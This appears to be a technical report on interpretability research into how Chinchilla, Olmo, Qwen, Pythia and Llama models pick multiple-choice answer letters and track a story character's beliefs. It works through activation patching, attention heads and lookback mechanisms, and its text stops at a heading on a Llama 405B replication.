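Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same kind of compensation after removing single heads in several families of models. They attribute a substantial part of it, possibly 30%, to the scaling factor. If $S$ is the factor before a head is removed and $S'$ the factor afterwards, and no other component reacts, the change in a token's logit is

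$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE$$

where $\Delta DE$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose that a token has a logit of 10 and that removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 shrinks the factor by 2%. The first term is then about +0.20 and the second about −0.51, so the logit drops by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Lieberum and colleagues report that patching one component of Chinchilla changes the scaling factor only slightly, because the last few layers dominate it. In this example, though, a slight change is enough to hide two fifths of a head's effect. The distortion is probably milder in their study, since they measured a letter's lead over the other three letters, which is usually smaller than its whole logit.

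Lieberum and colleagues used 1,024 prompts to break down the total effects by correct letter, and found that almost all 45 components had a negative effect on questions whose answer was B. Inserting a component's output from a question with the answer B made the model less likely to choose B. They aren't sure why, but suspect that some kind of backup behaviour distorts the single-component results.

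Ordinary backup behaviour wouldn't be enough to explain this. If later components cancel 70% of a patch, the total effect shrinks but stays positive. It becomes negative only if they cancel more than the whole patch. Rushing and Nanda observed such overcorrection on individual prompts, but there is no obvious reason for it to occur with nearly every component, or with only one of the four letters. The result is also hard to reconcile with the joint patch, in which the same components together restored most of the accuracy. At the least, the effects of single components in this circuit don't add up to the effect of the group.

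The total effects also varied greatly between prompts. L30 H26, for example, had a median effect of zero but a sizeable effect on some questions. Lieberum and colleagues considered removing components with low total effects from their list, since later components might be cancelling what those components write, but decided against it because of this variation and the results for B. The 45 components on the list are therefore those that write most strongly towards the correct letter, and some may make little difference to the answer.

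### Four kinds of heads, and MLPs that favour particular letters

Lieberum and colleagues sorted the 32 heads by the tokens from which they copy information. They multiplied the attention on each token by the length of its value vector, because a head may attend strongly to a token whose value vector is close to zero and so copy almost nothing. The patterns below all concern the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

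- **Correct-letter heads** attend to whichever of the four labels belongs to the correct answer. The head with the largest direct effect, L40 H62, is one of these.
- **Uniform heads** attend about equally to all four labels.
- **Single-letter heads** attend mostly to one fixed label, whichever answer is correct.
- **Amplification heads** attend to the last few tokens of the prompt. They come late in the network, and Lieberum and colleagues think that they strengthen a choice the model has already written there, but this is a guess based on their position and attention patterns.

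The boundaries between these groups are blurry, and a few heads fit none of them.

Only the correct-letter heads look like a general method for picking a letter. A head that always attends to label B can't choose between the four answers alone, though several single-letter heads might do so together. In an online discussion of Lieberum and colleagues' paper, one of the team mentions a hunch that some single-letter heads are primitive correct-letter heads that each work for one letter, but the team never looked into it.

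Most of the 13 MLPs also favour particular letters. A typical one contributes strongly when the correct answer is one of one or two letters, and contributes little or even does harm when it is any other. Lieberum and colleagues treated each MLP layer as one component, which may make the MLPs look simpler than they are. Each has 32,768 neurons, by the dimensions given in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. An MLP that favours both A and C could contain separate groups of neurons for the two letters, or a single group that responds to something the letters share.

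Chinchilla's 68% on MMLU comes from general heads and letter-specific components that each add to the logits, apparently without much coordination, rather than from a single procedure. An explanation based only on the correct-letter heads would leave out part of what produces the score.

### From the text of the answer to its letter

Before the study, one could have expected Chinchilla to reuse the induction head, a mechanism known from small models that continues repeated sequences. A head in an earlier layer marks each token with the identity of the token before it. The induction head then looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it.

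A similar method would work for multiple-choice questions. The model could copy the letter B onto the text of the second option, because the text comes after its label. At the end of the prompt, a head could then attend to the text of the correct answer and read the letter stored there.

The main route cannot be heads that read the letter from the text of the options and write it to the output, because nearly all of the 32 heads that write to the output attend to the labels or the last few tokens instead. The two exceptions are L24 H18 and L28 H23. L24 H18 affects the answer mostly through other heads, the opposite of what one would expect if it took this route.

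The activations at an option's label can't encode whether that option is correct. Label B, for example, comes before the text of option B, and causal masking prevents attention from drawing on later tokens. The model must therefore identify the correct option elsewhere and use the label only to find the matching letter.

A head could still pick the letter from the labels alone, because each label can receive information about the options before it. Lieberum and colleagues describe a rule for doing this. The head would not attend to labels that come after the correct answer. Each remaining label would get a score proportional to the number of wrong answers before it, and labels with higher scores would get more attention. If C is correct, the head does not attend to D and attends most to C, which has two wrong answers before it, while B has one and A has none. If A is correct, only A is left,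 because B, C and D all come after it. Lieberum and colleagues think that L30 H45 may use some version of this rule.

The correct-letter heads choose a label by how well its key matches the query at the last token, and that query changes with the answer. Lieberum and colleagues found that the keys on their own contain no usable information about which answer is correct, so the heads don't seem to identify the right label from its key alone.

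To find the source of this query, they patched individual connections from earlier components to the correct-letter heads at the last token and measured how much each correct-letter head's attention shifted to the correct label. Six earlier heads had the strongest effects, with L24 H18's the largest and most consistent.

Three of the six (L19 H51, L24 H18 and L26 H20) attend from the end of the prompt to the last tokens of the correct answer's text. Lieberum and colleagues call them content gatherers. Sometimes these heads divide their attention between two answers, which may reflect uncertainty about which is correct. The other three (L26 H32, L32 H26 and L35 H56) attend mostly to the last two tokens and resemble the amplification heads. Lieberum and colleagues speculate that they might clean up what the content gatherers have written.

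After attending to the right label, a correct-letter head must also raise the right letter's logit. Lieberum and colleagues used the residual stream at successive depths to calculate how much each head would add to each letter's logit if it put all of its attention on one label. The signal for the label's own letter grew steadily through the layers. It comes almost entirely from a scattered set of MLPs, mostly after layer 15, and different correct-letter heads rely on different MLPs. These MLPs behave the same way whichever answer is correct. Each label therefore carries its own letter, and the query determines which letter the head copies.

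At the last token, the content gatherers pick up information from the text of the correct answer. The correct-letter heads then use this information in their queries to attend to the matching label, and they raise the logit of its letter, possibly with help from the amplification heads. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a later study of other models, also concludes that models select an option before they link it to a symbol.

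Lieberum and colleagues drew this route as a diagram, with dashed lines for the connections they had not proven. They stressed that they had not validated the whole route, and the evidence is much stronger for some steps than for others.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The question shapes what the content gatherers search for | None; a hypothesis only |
| The meaning of an option collects at the last tokens of its text | No test; inferred from where the content gatherers attend |
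| Content gatherers copy information from the correct option to the end of the prompt | Attention patterns |
| Content gatherers set the queries of the correct-letter heads | Patching of single connections |
| MLPs store each letter at its label | Calculation from the activations and the heads' weights, without patching |
| The same MLPs also produce the keys by which the heads find a label | No test |
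| Correct-letter heads raise the logit of the correct letter | Direct effects, and the joint patch of all 45 components |
| Amplification heads strengthen the result | None beyond their late position and attention patterns |

The evidence is strongest for the later steps, as expected from a search that worked backwards from the output. The untested early steps include the one where the model determines which option is correct. Lieberum and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that the content gatherers' queries might hold a compressed version of the question, so that these heads only have to find the option most similar to it.

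The study also analysed synthetic questions about word fragments and found largely the same components at work, although it doesn't include those results. This makes it less likely that the circuit depends on the six exam subjects. But both sets of questions use the same four letters, so the comparison can't show whether the heads have a general method for finding an item in a list or one that works only for A, B, C and D.

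## How complete is the explanation of Chinchilla's answer-letter heads, and do other models work the same way?

Lieberum and colleagues investigated whether the correct-letter heads in Chinchilla 70B can find "the second item in a list" under any labels or work only for A, B, C and D. They reduced each head to a few directions, guessed what those directions stood for, and tested the guess on altered prompts.

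### Compressing the heads to three directions

An attention head scores each earlier token by the dot product of the query at the current position and the key at that token. Lieberum and colleagues collected these vectors from 1,024 exam questions, taking the query at the last token and the keys at the four labels. For each correct-letter head, they split every query and key into an average over the dataset (marked $\mu$) and a remainder that varies (marked $\delta$). The score then has four terms:

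$$q \cdot k = q_\delta \cdot k_\delta + q_\mu \cdot k_\delta + q_\delta \cdot k_\mu + q_\mu \cdot k_\mu$$

The average key $k_\mu$ is the same for all four labels, so the two terms that contain it cannot change which label gets the most attention. The term $q_\mu \cdot k_\delta$ held no useful information, though it would have identified the correct label if its key had marked that label as correct. Only $q_\delta \cdot k_\delta$ distinguished the correct label from the others. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that the average query instead helps separate labels from all other tokens.

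They then applied singular value decomposition, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to the centred queries and keys together. The query, key and value vectors each have 128 dimensions. For the queries and keys, three directions captured roughly 65–80% of the variance in every correct-letter head. For the values, which they did not centre, three directions captured 80–90%.

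On MMLU, too, the heads' direct effect on the correct letter stayed about the same when their queries, keys and values were compressed. Lieberum and colleagues also calculated the attention pattern for one question from the compressed queries and keys, inserted it into a run on another question, and measured how far the answer moved. The compressed pattern moved it as far as the full one did. The heads can therefore choose a label without the 20–35% of query and key variance that compression removes.

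In a plot of the three directions for L40 H62, the head with the largest direct effect, the keys form four tight clusters at the corners of a tetrahedron. The queries for each correct answer point towards the matching corner but are more spread out. Lieberum and colleagues think this spread may reflect the model's uncertainty about the answer.

The tetrahedron looks like a discovery about how Chinchilla represents a list, but the task and the method account for much of it. Once the overall mean is subtracted, the centres of the four key clusters must add up to zero:

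$$\bar k_A + \bar k_B + \bar k_C + \bar k_D = 0$$

Centring makes the four keys sum to zero, so any one of them can be calculated from the other three, and together they span at most three dimensions. A head that can select any of the four labels needs at least two dimensions. If the keys lay on a straight line, the one with the largest dot product would always be at an end, and the two labels in the middle could never be selected.

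If the four labels' keys barely change from question to question, three directions contain nearly everything that distinguishes one label from another, whatever those directions mean. The informative findings are that the keys are this stable and that they span all three dimensions instead of lying in a plane. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that label keys can look highly structured simply because the labels are different tokens.

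The clusters are also generally less distinct than they look in the plot of L40 H62. In every correct-letter head, the centres for at least two letters overlap significantly, so a query for one of these letters also partly matches the key of the other.

### What happens under other labels

Lieberum and colleagues guessed that the three directions encode an item's position in a list. If so, directions found on ordinary prompts should still work when the labels or the layout change. To test this, they repeated the attention experiment on altered prompts, again compressing the queries and keys to the original three directions. They did not compress the values, because the values seem to encode the label itself, and directions fitted to A, B, C and D can't represent a label such as 3.

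| Change to the prompt | Result |
|---|---|
| Full stops or semicolons instead of line breaks | No significant difference |
| No opening sentence about "a highly knowledgeable and intelligent AI" | No significant difference |
| Random capital letters as labels, such as O, E, B, P | The compressed heads recover one third to one half of the loss |
| Digits as labels | Chinchilla itself does badly, and the heads seem to contribute nothing |

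The result for random letters suggests that part of what the directions encode applies to any lettered list and part is specific to A–D. The test with digits is less informative. Lieberum and colleagues also had to reword the prompt, because Chinchilla reads a digit in brackets as a single token, and the model failed at the task, so the test can't show whether the mechanism generalizes. From a brief look, they report that the values at the digits seemed intact but the heads barely attended to them, which would mean that the failure lies in finding the label rather than copying it.

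The direction and length of the vectors help explain the partial result for letters. In L40 H62, the keys under changed labels usually point in almost the same direction as the original keys for the same list position, and the queries mostly have a cosine similarity above 0.6 with them. But the vectors are shorter, so they lie closer to the average.

In an invented example, the correct label's score in an ordinary prompt is 4 higher than each of the other three. The correct label then gets 95% of the head's attention to the labels. If the centred query and key both shrink to half their length, the lead falls to 1 and the share to 48%. The correct label still gets the most attention, but over half of what the head copies now comes from wrong labels.

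Lieberum and colleagues offer two interpretations. The directions may mix an item's number with the identity of its letter, or the model may represent list order in general, but in a way that works best for A–D because lists labelled X, P, B, G were rare in its training data. Their experiments don't show which is right, but they are evidence against a third possibility, that the heads match absolute positions, such as the 110th token. The transferred attention still worked even though the two questions in each experiment usually had different lengths, which put their labels at different positions.

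### A short program, and where it goes wrong

The researchers also tried to write each correct-letter head as a computer program, since mechanistic interpretability is often described as reverse engineering. In abridged form, their program does the following:

```
item_nums        <- list number stored at each token   (keys)
correct_item_num <- list number of the right answer    (query)
position         <- where the two match best
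letter           <- identity of the token there        (value)
raise the logit of letter
```

Lieberum and colleagues acknowledge that this is little more than the standard definition of attention with new names for the parts. How much it explains depends on whether the names are accurate, and `item_nums` is only roughly accurate. A true list number would be the same for the second option whether its label was B, Q or 2. In Chinchilla, the vector points in a similar direction in each case, but it is shorter for random letters and shorter still for digits.

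The program also selects a single position, whereas a real head takes a weighted average over all positions. The difference is negligible when one label gets 95% of the attention but matters when it gets 48%. The program does not predict what the head would do with options labelled 1, 2, C and D, a case that Lieberum and colleagues mention but did not test. They conclude that such code can be useful for describing how a whole circuit fits together, but that describing one head in detail probably requires linear algebra.

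The explanation of how these heads pick a label is good for ordinary exam questions but only partial for unfamiliar labels. It also doesn't cover how the model forms the query, which already contains the answer. The team examined the heads only on multiple-choice questions, so what the heads do in other text is unknown.

### Small models that can pick the letter

Later models with far fewer parameters have the skill, which Lieberum and colleagues described in 2023 as emerging only at scale. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues tested models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama 3.1, Olmo and Qwen 2.5 families. They used MMLU, a common-sense test called HellaSwag, and a simple task of their own.

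Wiegreffe and colleagues' task includes the answer in the question, as in "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?", followed by four colours. Every model could name the colour when asked to write it out, so any errors on the multiple-choice version came from the format. To make sure that a model wasn't just favouring one letter, they put the correct answer in each of the four places in turn. They also repeated the test with the labels Q, Z, R, X and with 1, 2, 3, 4. Many models got all or nearly all of the questions right, and most could handle all three sets of labels. Even Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters did well enough on all three datasets for the team to study its internals.

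The most direct evidence against a size threshold comes from following one model through training. The base version of Olmo 7B went from near chance to nearly 100% on the colour task between steps 80,000 and 100,000, out of about 652,000. So a model with 7 billion parameters can learn the skill with enough training, and it doesn't need instruction tuning (the later training that teaches a model to follow requests).

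This supports Lieberum and colleagues' suspicion that Chinchilla 7B had seen too few multiple-choice questions, but doesn't prove it, because newer models differ from Chinchilla in architecture and in the amount and content of their training text. The small models' success with digits is also not directly comparable to Chinchilla's failure, because Wiegreffe and colleagues put three solved examples with matching labels in each prompt, while the circuit experiments on Chinchilla used none.

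### Do their circuits resemble Chinchilla's?

To find where a model selects its answer, Wiegreffe and colleagues ran the same question twice with the correct answer in different positions. They then replaced the last token's residual stream after a given layer with its counterpart from the other run. In the instruction-tuned Olmo 7B, layer 24 of 32 was decisive for the colour task and for HellaSwag. When they patched the heads one by one, a single head accounted for the effect. Later layers then raised the logit of the chosen letter, and only one to four of the 32 heads in a layer contributed noticeably.

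Some of these heads favour particular letters, as some do in Chinchilla. The MLPs differ more between the two models. In Olmo they raised the logits of all the answer letters about equally, and attention determined which letter was chosen, whereas most of the 13 MLPs on the Chinchilla list favour one or two letters.

Unusual labels also revealed a step that the work on Chinchilla hadn't found. On questions labelled Q, Z, R, X, Olmo and Qwen first gave noticeable probability to A, B, C and D, which weren't in the prompt, and then switched abruptly to the right set of letters, at layer 29 in Olmo and layer 23 of 28 in Qwen. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that Olmo's layer 24 may encode the position of the answer, and layer 29 the token that labels it. That would fit the idea of a list number most closely tied to A–D, though Olmo is a different model from Chinchilla.

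*When Models Decide and When They Bind* tested the same separation with linear probes on Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B. It trained the probes to identify the correct option from the residual stream on school science questions, then reassigned the letters at random, kept the order of the answers, and applied the probes without retraining. Just after the last option, the probes could still identify the correct answer's position in the list but not its new letter. Near the end of the prompt, they could identify the new letter but not the position. Shuffling the letters also changed the geometry of the label representations substantially in Qwen but much less in Llama, which seemed to rely more on order. So even these two small models differ in how much they mix an option's position with its letter.

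A larger difference is where the important heads attend. Sun and colleagues studied Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 4B, OLMo 2 7B and Gemma 3 12B on factual questions that the models normally answered correctly. They added a persuasive passage in favour of a wrong option and kept the cases where the model then chose that option. Then they restored one component at a time to its state in the run without the passage. In each model, one or two middle-layer heads, which they call decision heads, accounted for most of the recovery.

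These heads attend mainly to the line break at the end of an option, not to its label. In Llama 3 8B, restoring only the leading head's attention pattern raised the probability of the correct answer by 42 percentage points on average, compared with 47 for restoring its whole output. The head therefore works mostly by selecting an option and copying what the model has stored there. An earlier study, *Listening to the Wise Few* (2024), reports similar "select-and-copy" heads, which attend to the line break after the correct option, in all the models it tested. Switching off all of these heads in Llama 3.1 8B reduced accuracy to near chance.

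Sun and colleagues also found that each option's last token has a score along one direction in the key, and the option with the highest score gets the most attention. The query mainly sets how sharply the attention is concentrated. When they raised an option's score, the models chose that option more often. In Chinchilla's correct-letter heads, the query carries the answer instead. Causal masking partly explains this difference, because a line break comes after its option's text and can encode the model's judgment of it, while a label comes too early to do so.

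In these smaller models, the end of each option already encodes which of the four options it belongs to, and the decision heads copy that information. Lieberum and colleagues ruled out a similar mechanism, in which heads get the letter from the text of the option, as the main one in Chinchilla.

Some of the difference may come from how the two teams searched. Lieberum and colleagues started with the components that write most strongly to the output, which favours heads at the end of the circuit. Sun and colleagues patched each component and measured the change in the answer, which also picks up earlier heads. The component that stood out in Chinchilla when measured by patching was L24 H18, a content gatherer that attends to the end of the correct answer's text. Sun and colleagues consider their decision heads closer to the content gatherers than to the correct-letter heads.

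The smaller models could also have something like correct-letter heads in later layers. Wiegreffe and colleagues may have missed such heads in Olmo because they measured what its later heads write, not where they attend. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) studied Qwen2.5-VL, a model that also takes images, and identified four heads that concentrate their attention on a single option label. This attention varied with the set of labels, which looks like Chinchilla's behaviour with random letters, but the label a head attends to isn't necessarily the correct one.

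Sun and colleagues tested whether the attention heads they had identified also matter outside persuasion. They used pairs of questions that differ only in an added sentence of evidence, which makes one answer correct, and copied a single head's output from the version with the evidence to the version without it. This changed the answer to the correct one in 44.6% of cases for the leading heads in Llama and 47.4% in Gemma, but in only 6.0% for the strongest head in Qwen. Even among small models, then, not all have a circuit with one dominant head.

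The models studied by Sun and colleagues, by Wiegreffe and colleagues and in *When Models Decide and When They Bind* have at most 12 billion parameters, so none of this work describes a second multiple-choice circuit at Chinchilla's size. The nearest comparison for Llama 70B comes from a different task, following what characters in a story believe, in which the model also uses information about order to look things up.

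### What stays constant across Pythia models

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) give more systematic evidence on whether circuits persist across model sizes. They searched for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, over 300 billion tokens of training. These models share their training data and have public checkpoints from throughout training.

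The four tasks were naming the right person in sentences like the one about Mary and John, choosing a pronoun that fits a name, completing a range of years with a later year, and making a verb agree with its subject. Tigges and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much each connection mattered, which is much faster than patching each one. For each model, task and checkpoint, they then looked for the smallest circuit that reached at least 80% of the full model's performance.

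Tigges and colleagues analysed the Mary-and-John task in the most detail, in models from 160 million parameters up. **Name-mover heads** attend to a name and copy it to the output, and **S-inhibition heads** direct them away from the repeated name. Once the circuit had formed, these steps persisted through the rest of training, and they were the same across model sizes. For each step, they compared the effect of disabling the expected heads with the effect of disabling everything that could influence that step. The expected heads generally accounted for more than 50% of the effect, and over 70% in the last step.

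Individual heads were much less stable. In the 160-million-parameter version, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion, but performance didn't collapse. Other heads take over when this happens. Larger models also tended to have circuits with more components, with correlations between model size and circuit size of 0.6 to 0.9, depending on the task. The 160-million-parameter version lacked one type of head that the others used, so the algorithm wasn't entirely the same across models.

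Chinchilla broadly fits this pattern. Its correct-letter heads resemble name movers, since both attend to one of several candidates and copy it to the output. Its content gatherers resemble S-inhibition heads, since both write information at the last token that determines where the copying heads attend. This two-part arrangement appears in a model of 160 million parameters and in one of 70 billion, on different tasks. There is little evidence on whether the number of components involved grows with model size, because the teams that found 45 components behind most of Chinchilla's direct effect and a single decisive head in Olmo counted in very different ways.

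Tigges and colleagues' results can't show that Chinchilla's circuit could have been predicted from a small model. They chose tasks that small models can do, and they warn that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms. They also studied only one model family, whose members share an architecture and training data. The multiple-choice studies compare different families, whose heads attend to different tokens and whose MLPs play different roles.

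They found that additional parameters didn't make Pythia models learn faster above a certain size, which depended on the task, and that the relevant heads appeared after similar numbers of tokens in small and large models. If picking a letter develops in the same way, Chinchilla 7B may have stopped training before the skill appeared. Testing this would take checkpoints from several sizes of one model family trained on enough multiple-choice questions.

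## How do Llama 70B and Llama 405B keep track of what a character believes?

"Theory of mind" is the ability to work out what other people know, want or believe. A classic test for children is the Sally-Anne test, in which Anne moves a toy while Sally is out of the room and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. Language models pass some tests of this kind and fail others, but their scores show little about how they arrive at the answers.

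Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) used activation patching to trace how Llama 3 70B keeps track of what a character believes, then repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 405B. Their paper, *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, appears to be the most complete causal study of a model with 405 billion parameters.

### The stories, and which models can follow them

Patching works best with pairs of texts that differ in only one respect. Most theory-of-mind tests lack such pairs, and many are hard for models. The benchmark BigToM has pairs, but its stories often stop making sense when one detail changes. For example, if someone opens a gate and floodwater escapes, the rest of the story makes no sense if the gate stays closed.

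Prakash and colleagues therefore wrote their own dataset, CausalToM. In a typical story, Bob and Carla work in a busy restaurant. Two events follow: "To complete an order, Bob grabs an opaque bottle and fills it with beer" and "Then Carla grabs another opaque cup and fills it with coffee." The prompt ends with a question such as "What does Carla believe the cup contains?" The stories draw on 103 names, 21 containers and 23 contents, and the researchers can change any one element while keeping the rest the same.

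According to the prompt's instructions, characters know only about actions that they perform or can observe, and the answer is "unknown" if a character has no belief about a container. The correct answer for Bob and the cup is therefore "unknown". In a harder version, the story also specifies who can observe whom. If it adds "Bob can observe Carla's actions", the correct answer becomes "coffee".

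The table shows average accuracy over ten runs of 100 stories each. All the models are instruction-tuned.

| Model | Without visibility sentences | With visibility sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94.8% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 34.9% | 8.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.2% | 31.0% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 52.2% | 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 96.2% | 91.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.7% | 38.8% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 81.4% | 67.9% |
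| Llama 3 70B | 95.2% | 92.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 88.3% | 97.0% |

Only Qwen2.5 14B and the two large Llamas score above 80% on both versions. Size helps within the Llama family, although Llama 405B does worse than Llama 70B on the easier stories. Qwen2.5 14B also beats models twice its size from other developers. Instruction tuning matters too, since the base version of Qwen2.5 14B scores only 43.3% with visibility sentences.

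For the patching experiments, Prakash and colleagues kept only stories that the model answered correctly.

### Two lookups to find one word

A language model processes the story before the question, so it has to store the events before it has any information about which ones it will need. Prakash and colleagues propose that Llama 70B does this with **ordering IDs**. An ordering ID is a component of the residual stream that marks a name, a container or a drink as the first or second of its kind. In the example, Bob, the bottle and beer are each marked as first, and Carla, the cup and coffee are each marked as second.

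When the question is about Carla and the cup, the proposed procedure runs as follows:

1. While processing the story, the model copies the ordering IDs of Carla and the cup to the word "coffee". This copy is the **address**. In the same place the model stores coffee's own ordering ID, "second drink", which is the **payload**.
2. While processing the question, it retrieves the ordering IDs of Carla and the cup from the story and copies them to the last token of the prompt. This copy is the **pointer**.
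3. At the last token, attention matches the pointer to the address at "coffee" and brings back the payload, "second drink". This is the **binding lookback**, because it relies on the link between a character, a container and a drink.
4. "Second drink" now serves as a new pointer. Attention matches it to the same ordering ID at "coffee" and this time brings back the word itself. This is the **answer lookback**.

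The names come from programming, where a pointer is a value that specifies where in memory to find another value. In the model, the matching uses the ordinary attention computation. If $p$ is the pointer in the residual stream at the last token and $a$ is the address at an earlier token, an attention head scores the match as

$$(W_Q\,p)\cdot(W_K\,a)$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the head's query and key matrices. Because $p$ and $a$ are copies of the same information, training can shape the matrices so that their product is large for matching IDs and small for others.

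Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, also match a query to a key and copy what they find. But an induction head searches for the token at its current position, so the query requires no information from elsewhere in the prompt. A CausalToM prompt ends with the colon after "Answer", which has no connection with Carla or the cup. In a lookback, the model must copy the same information to both the word it will retrieve and the position from which it will search. Prakash and colleagues call this difference fundamental, although the final match-and-copy step is much the same in both mechanisms.

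### The experiment with beer and tea

The clearest evidence comes from a pair of stories that end in the same question. *LLMs use Lookbacks to solve simple Theory of Mind tasks*, the team's conference slides, gives this example:

| | First event | Second event | Carla's belief about the cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original story | Bob fills a bottle with beer | Carla fills a cup with coffee | coffee |
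| Other story | Carla fills a cup with tea | Bob fills a bottle with water | tea |

The researchers ran the model on the other story and saved the residual stream vector at the last token after a given layer. They then ran it on the original story, replacing the vector at the same position with the saved one, and recorded the answer. They repeated this for each layer, using 80 pairs of stories.

The model's answer depends on what the saved vector contains. If it contains only the names from the question, the model should still answer "coffee", because both questions are about Carla and the cup. If it already contains the retrieved word, the model should answer "tea". If it contains the ordering ID "first drink", the model should look up the first drink in the original story and answer "beer".

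When Prakash and colleagues patched any layer from 34 to 52 (out of 80), the model answered "beer" almost every time. From layer 56 on, it answered "tea" almost every time. They conclude that until layer 52, the last token holds a pointer, and that the answer lookback replaces the pointer with the word itself between layers 52 and 56.

"Beer" is the more informative result because neither run would normally produce it. Many patches carry over the other run's answer, which shows only that the patched vector contained that answer or something that leads to it. Here, "beer" doesn't appear in the story that supplied the vector, so the patch cannot have inserted it. The vector must have determined which drink later layers retrieved from the original story.

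It is unlikely that the patch only disrupts the retrieval of "coffee" and the model falls back on the only other drink in the story. A disrupted model could also answer "unknown" or keep answering "coffee", so it wouldn't switch to "beer" nearly every time. Stories with three drinks would test this more strictly, because there would be two wrong drinks to choose from. Prakash and colleagues ran such stories on Qwen2.5 14B and report the same mechanism, but they did not patch either Llama on them.

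Another ambiguity is that the pointer could stand for a token position instead of "second", because the stories follow a fixed template that always puts the second drink at about the same place in the text. Results on BigToM provide some evidence against this. Prakash and colleagues paired completely different BigToM stories in the same way, and patching layers 33 to 51 again made the model choose the other candidate answer from the original story, such as "oat milk" instead of "almond milk". A token position from one story would rarely match the position of the right words in an unrelated one.

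The pointer and the payload also take up little of the residual stream. To isolate them, the researchers collected activations from 500 stories, calculated the main directions along which these vary, and trained a mask to select the directions that matter. They then replaced only that part of the vector:

$$h_{\text{new}} = P\,h_{\text{other}} + (I - P)\,h_{\text{original}}$$

Here $P$ is the projection onto the selected directions and $I$ is the identity matrix. Of the 8,192 dimensions, the mask selected 20 for the pointer and 33 for the word. The researchers trained the mask to produce the predicted answer, but directions that merely push the model towards one drink wouldn't be enough to do this, because the right word differs from story to story and the researchers checked the mask on 80 further pairs.

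### Evidence for the link between character, container and drink

The beer experiment doesn't show that there are two separate lookups, because the model would also answer "beer" if it went straight from a pointer meaning "first character, first container" to the word. The evidence for the binding lookback comes from patches at other tokens.

In one of these experiments, the researchers reversed the order of the story's two sentences without changing any words. They then copied the vectors at "beer" and "coffee" from the reversed story into the original, replacing the vectors at the same words. "Beer" now carried the ordering IDs of the second character and container, and "coffee" carried those of the first. When asked about Carla, the second character, the model answered "beer". This worked best between layers 33 and 38.

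Another experiment tested whether the model makes two copies of the ordering IDs. The researchers swapped the ordering IDs at the characters and containers in the story. If the address and the pointer are both copies of these IDs, they should change together, still match, and lead to "coffee" as before. As predicted, this swap alone did not produce the other drink. But when the researchers also held the vectors at the drinks fixed, so that the pointer changed but the address did not, the model answered "beer". This worked between layers 20 and 34. If the model made only one copy, it would be hard to explain why the swap changes the answer only when the drink vectors are held fixed.

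The layers suggest a sequence:

| Where in the prompt | What it holds | Layers (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| Names and containers in the story | Their ordering IDs | 20–34 |
| Drinks in the story | Address and "first drink" or "second drink" | 33–38 |
| Last token | "First drink" or "second drink" | 34–52 |
| Last token | The word itself | from 56 |

The gap between layers 38 and 52 supports the idea of two lookups, since the model seems to have used the link to Carla and the cup long before it retrieves the word. But in the answer lookback, attention has to find the ordering ID "second drink" at the right word, so the patch that moved this ID onto "beer" should keep producing "beer" until about layer 52. Instead, it was most effective only up to layer 38. Perhaps the model also stores the drink's ordering ID at a neighbouring token. The answer lookback may also rely partly on the word's position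 in the text, which this patch doesn't change.

The account also doesn't explain how the model produces "unknown" when a pointer matches neither address. Prakash and colleagues wrote the procedure as pseudocode, but it covers only pointers that match the first or second address. If the question is about Carla and the bottle, the pointer combines one character's ordering ID with the ID of the other character's container, so it matches neither. The researchers show that correcting one of the IDs by patching changes the answer from "unknown" to a drink, so the mismatch does affect the answer.

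An early preprint of *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* reports that, in these tests, the ordering IDs of the character and container in the question took up subspaces of at most 5 and 7 dimensions, compared with 29 and 58 for those in the story.

The study also doesn't identify which attention heads carry out the lookbacks, though some must, since only attention moves information between tokens. Prakash and colleagues compared the heads' weights with the pointer and payload subspaces and found the best matches in later layers, but they didn't patch individual heads. In this respect their analysis is less detailed than the Chinchilla analysis, although its causal tests cover more of the route from the story to the answer.

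### When one character can see the other

For stories with visibility sentences, such as "Carla can observe Bob's actions", Prakash and colleagues propose a third lookup, the visibility lookback. They think the model attaches a "visibility ID" to the sentence and copies the ID to the tokens that follow. Attention later uses the ID to retrieve information about the character being watched.

The test again uses two stories. In one, Karen can't see what Max puts in a jar, so her belief about the jar is "unknown". In the other, the first character can see the second. The researchers moved vectors from that story into Karen's and checked whether the answer changed to "coffee", which is what Max put in the jar.

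| Tokens patched | Layers at which the answer changes |
|---|---|
| Visibility sentences only | 10–23 |
| Question and answer tokens only | after 31 |
| Both | after 10 |

In the slides, the vectors come from a story about Carla and Bob and are patched into a story about Karen and Max. The patch works from layer 10 on despite the different names, so by then the model presumably represents the sentence as "the first character can observe the second".

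Between layers 24 and 31, patching either part alone is not enough. Prakash and colleagues interpret this as a sign of a lookback, because patching one part changes only the address or only the pointer, so the two no longer match. However, the same result would appear if the information moved gradually from the visibility sentences to the question, with each place holding only some of it for several layers. Patching both places can't distinguish between these explanations. Causal masking keeps information about the visibility sentences out of earlier tokens, so replacing everything from those sentences onwards replaces all of that information under either explanation.

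The researchers also don't know what the visibility lookback retrieves. They suspect that it's the ordering ID of the character being watched. To test this, they blocked attention from the second visibility sentence to earlier sentences, which made the patch less successful. This shows that the second visibility sentence draws on earlier text, but the test doesn't identify which information it uses. The explanation of the visibility lookback is therefore much less certain than that of the answer lookback.

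### The replication on Llama 405B

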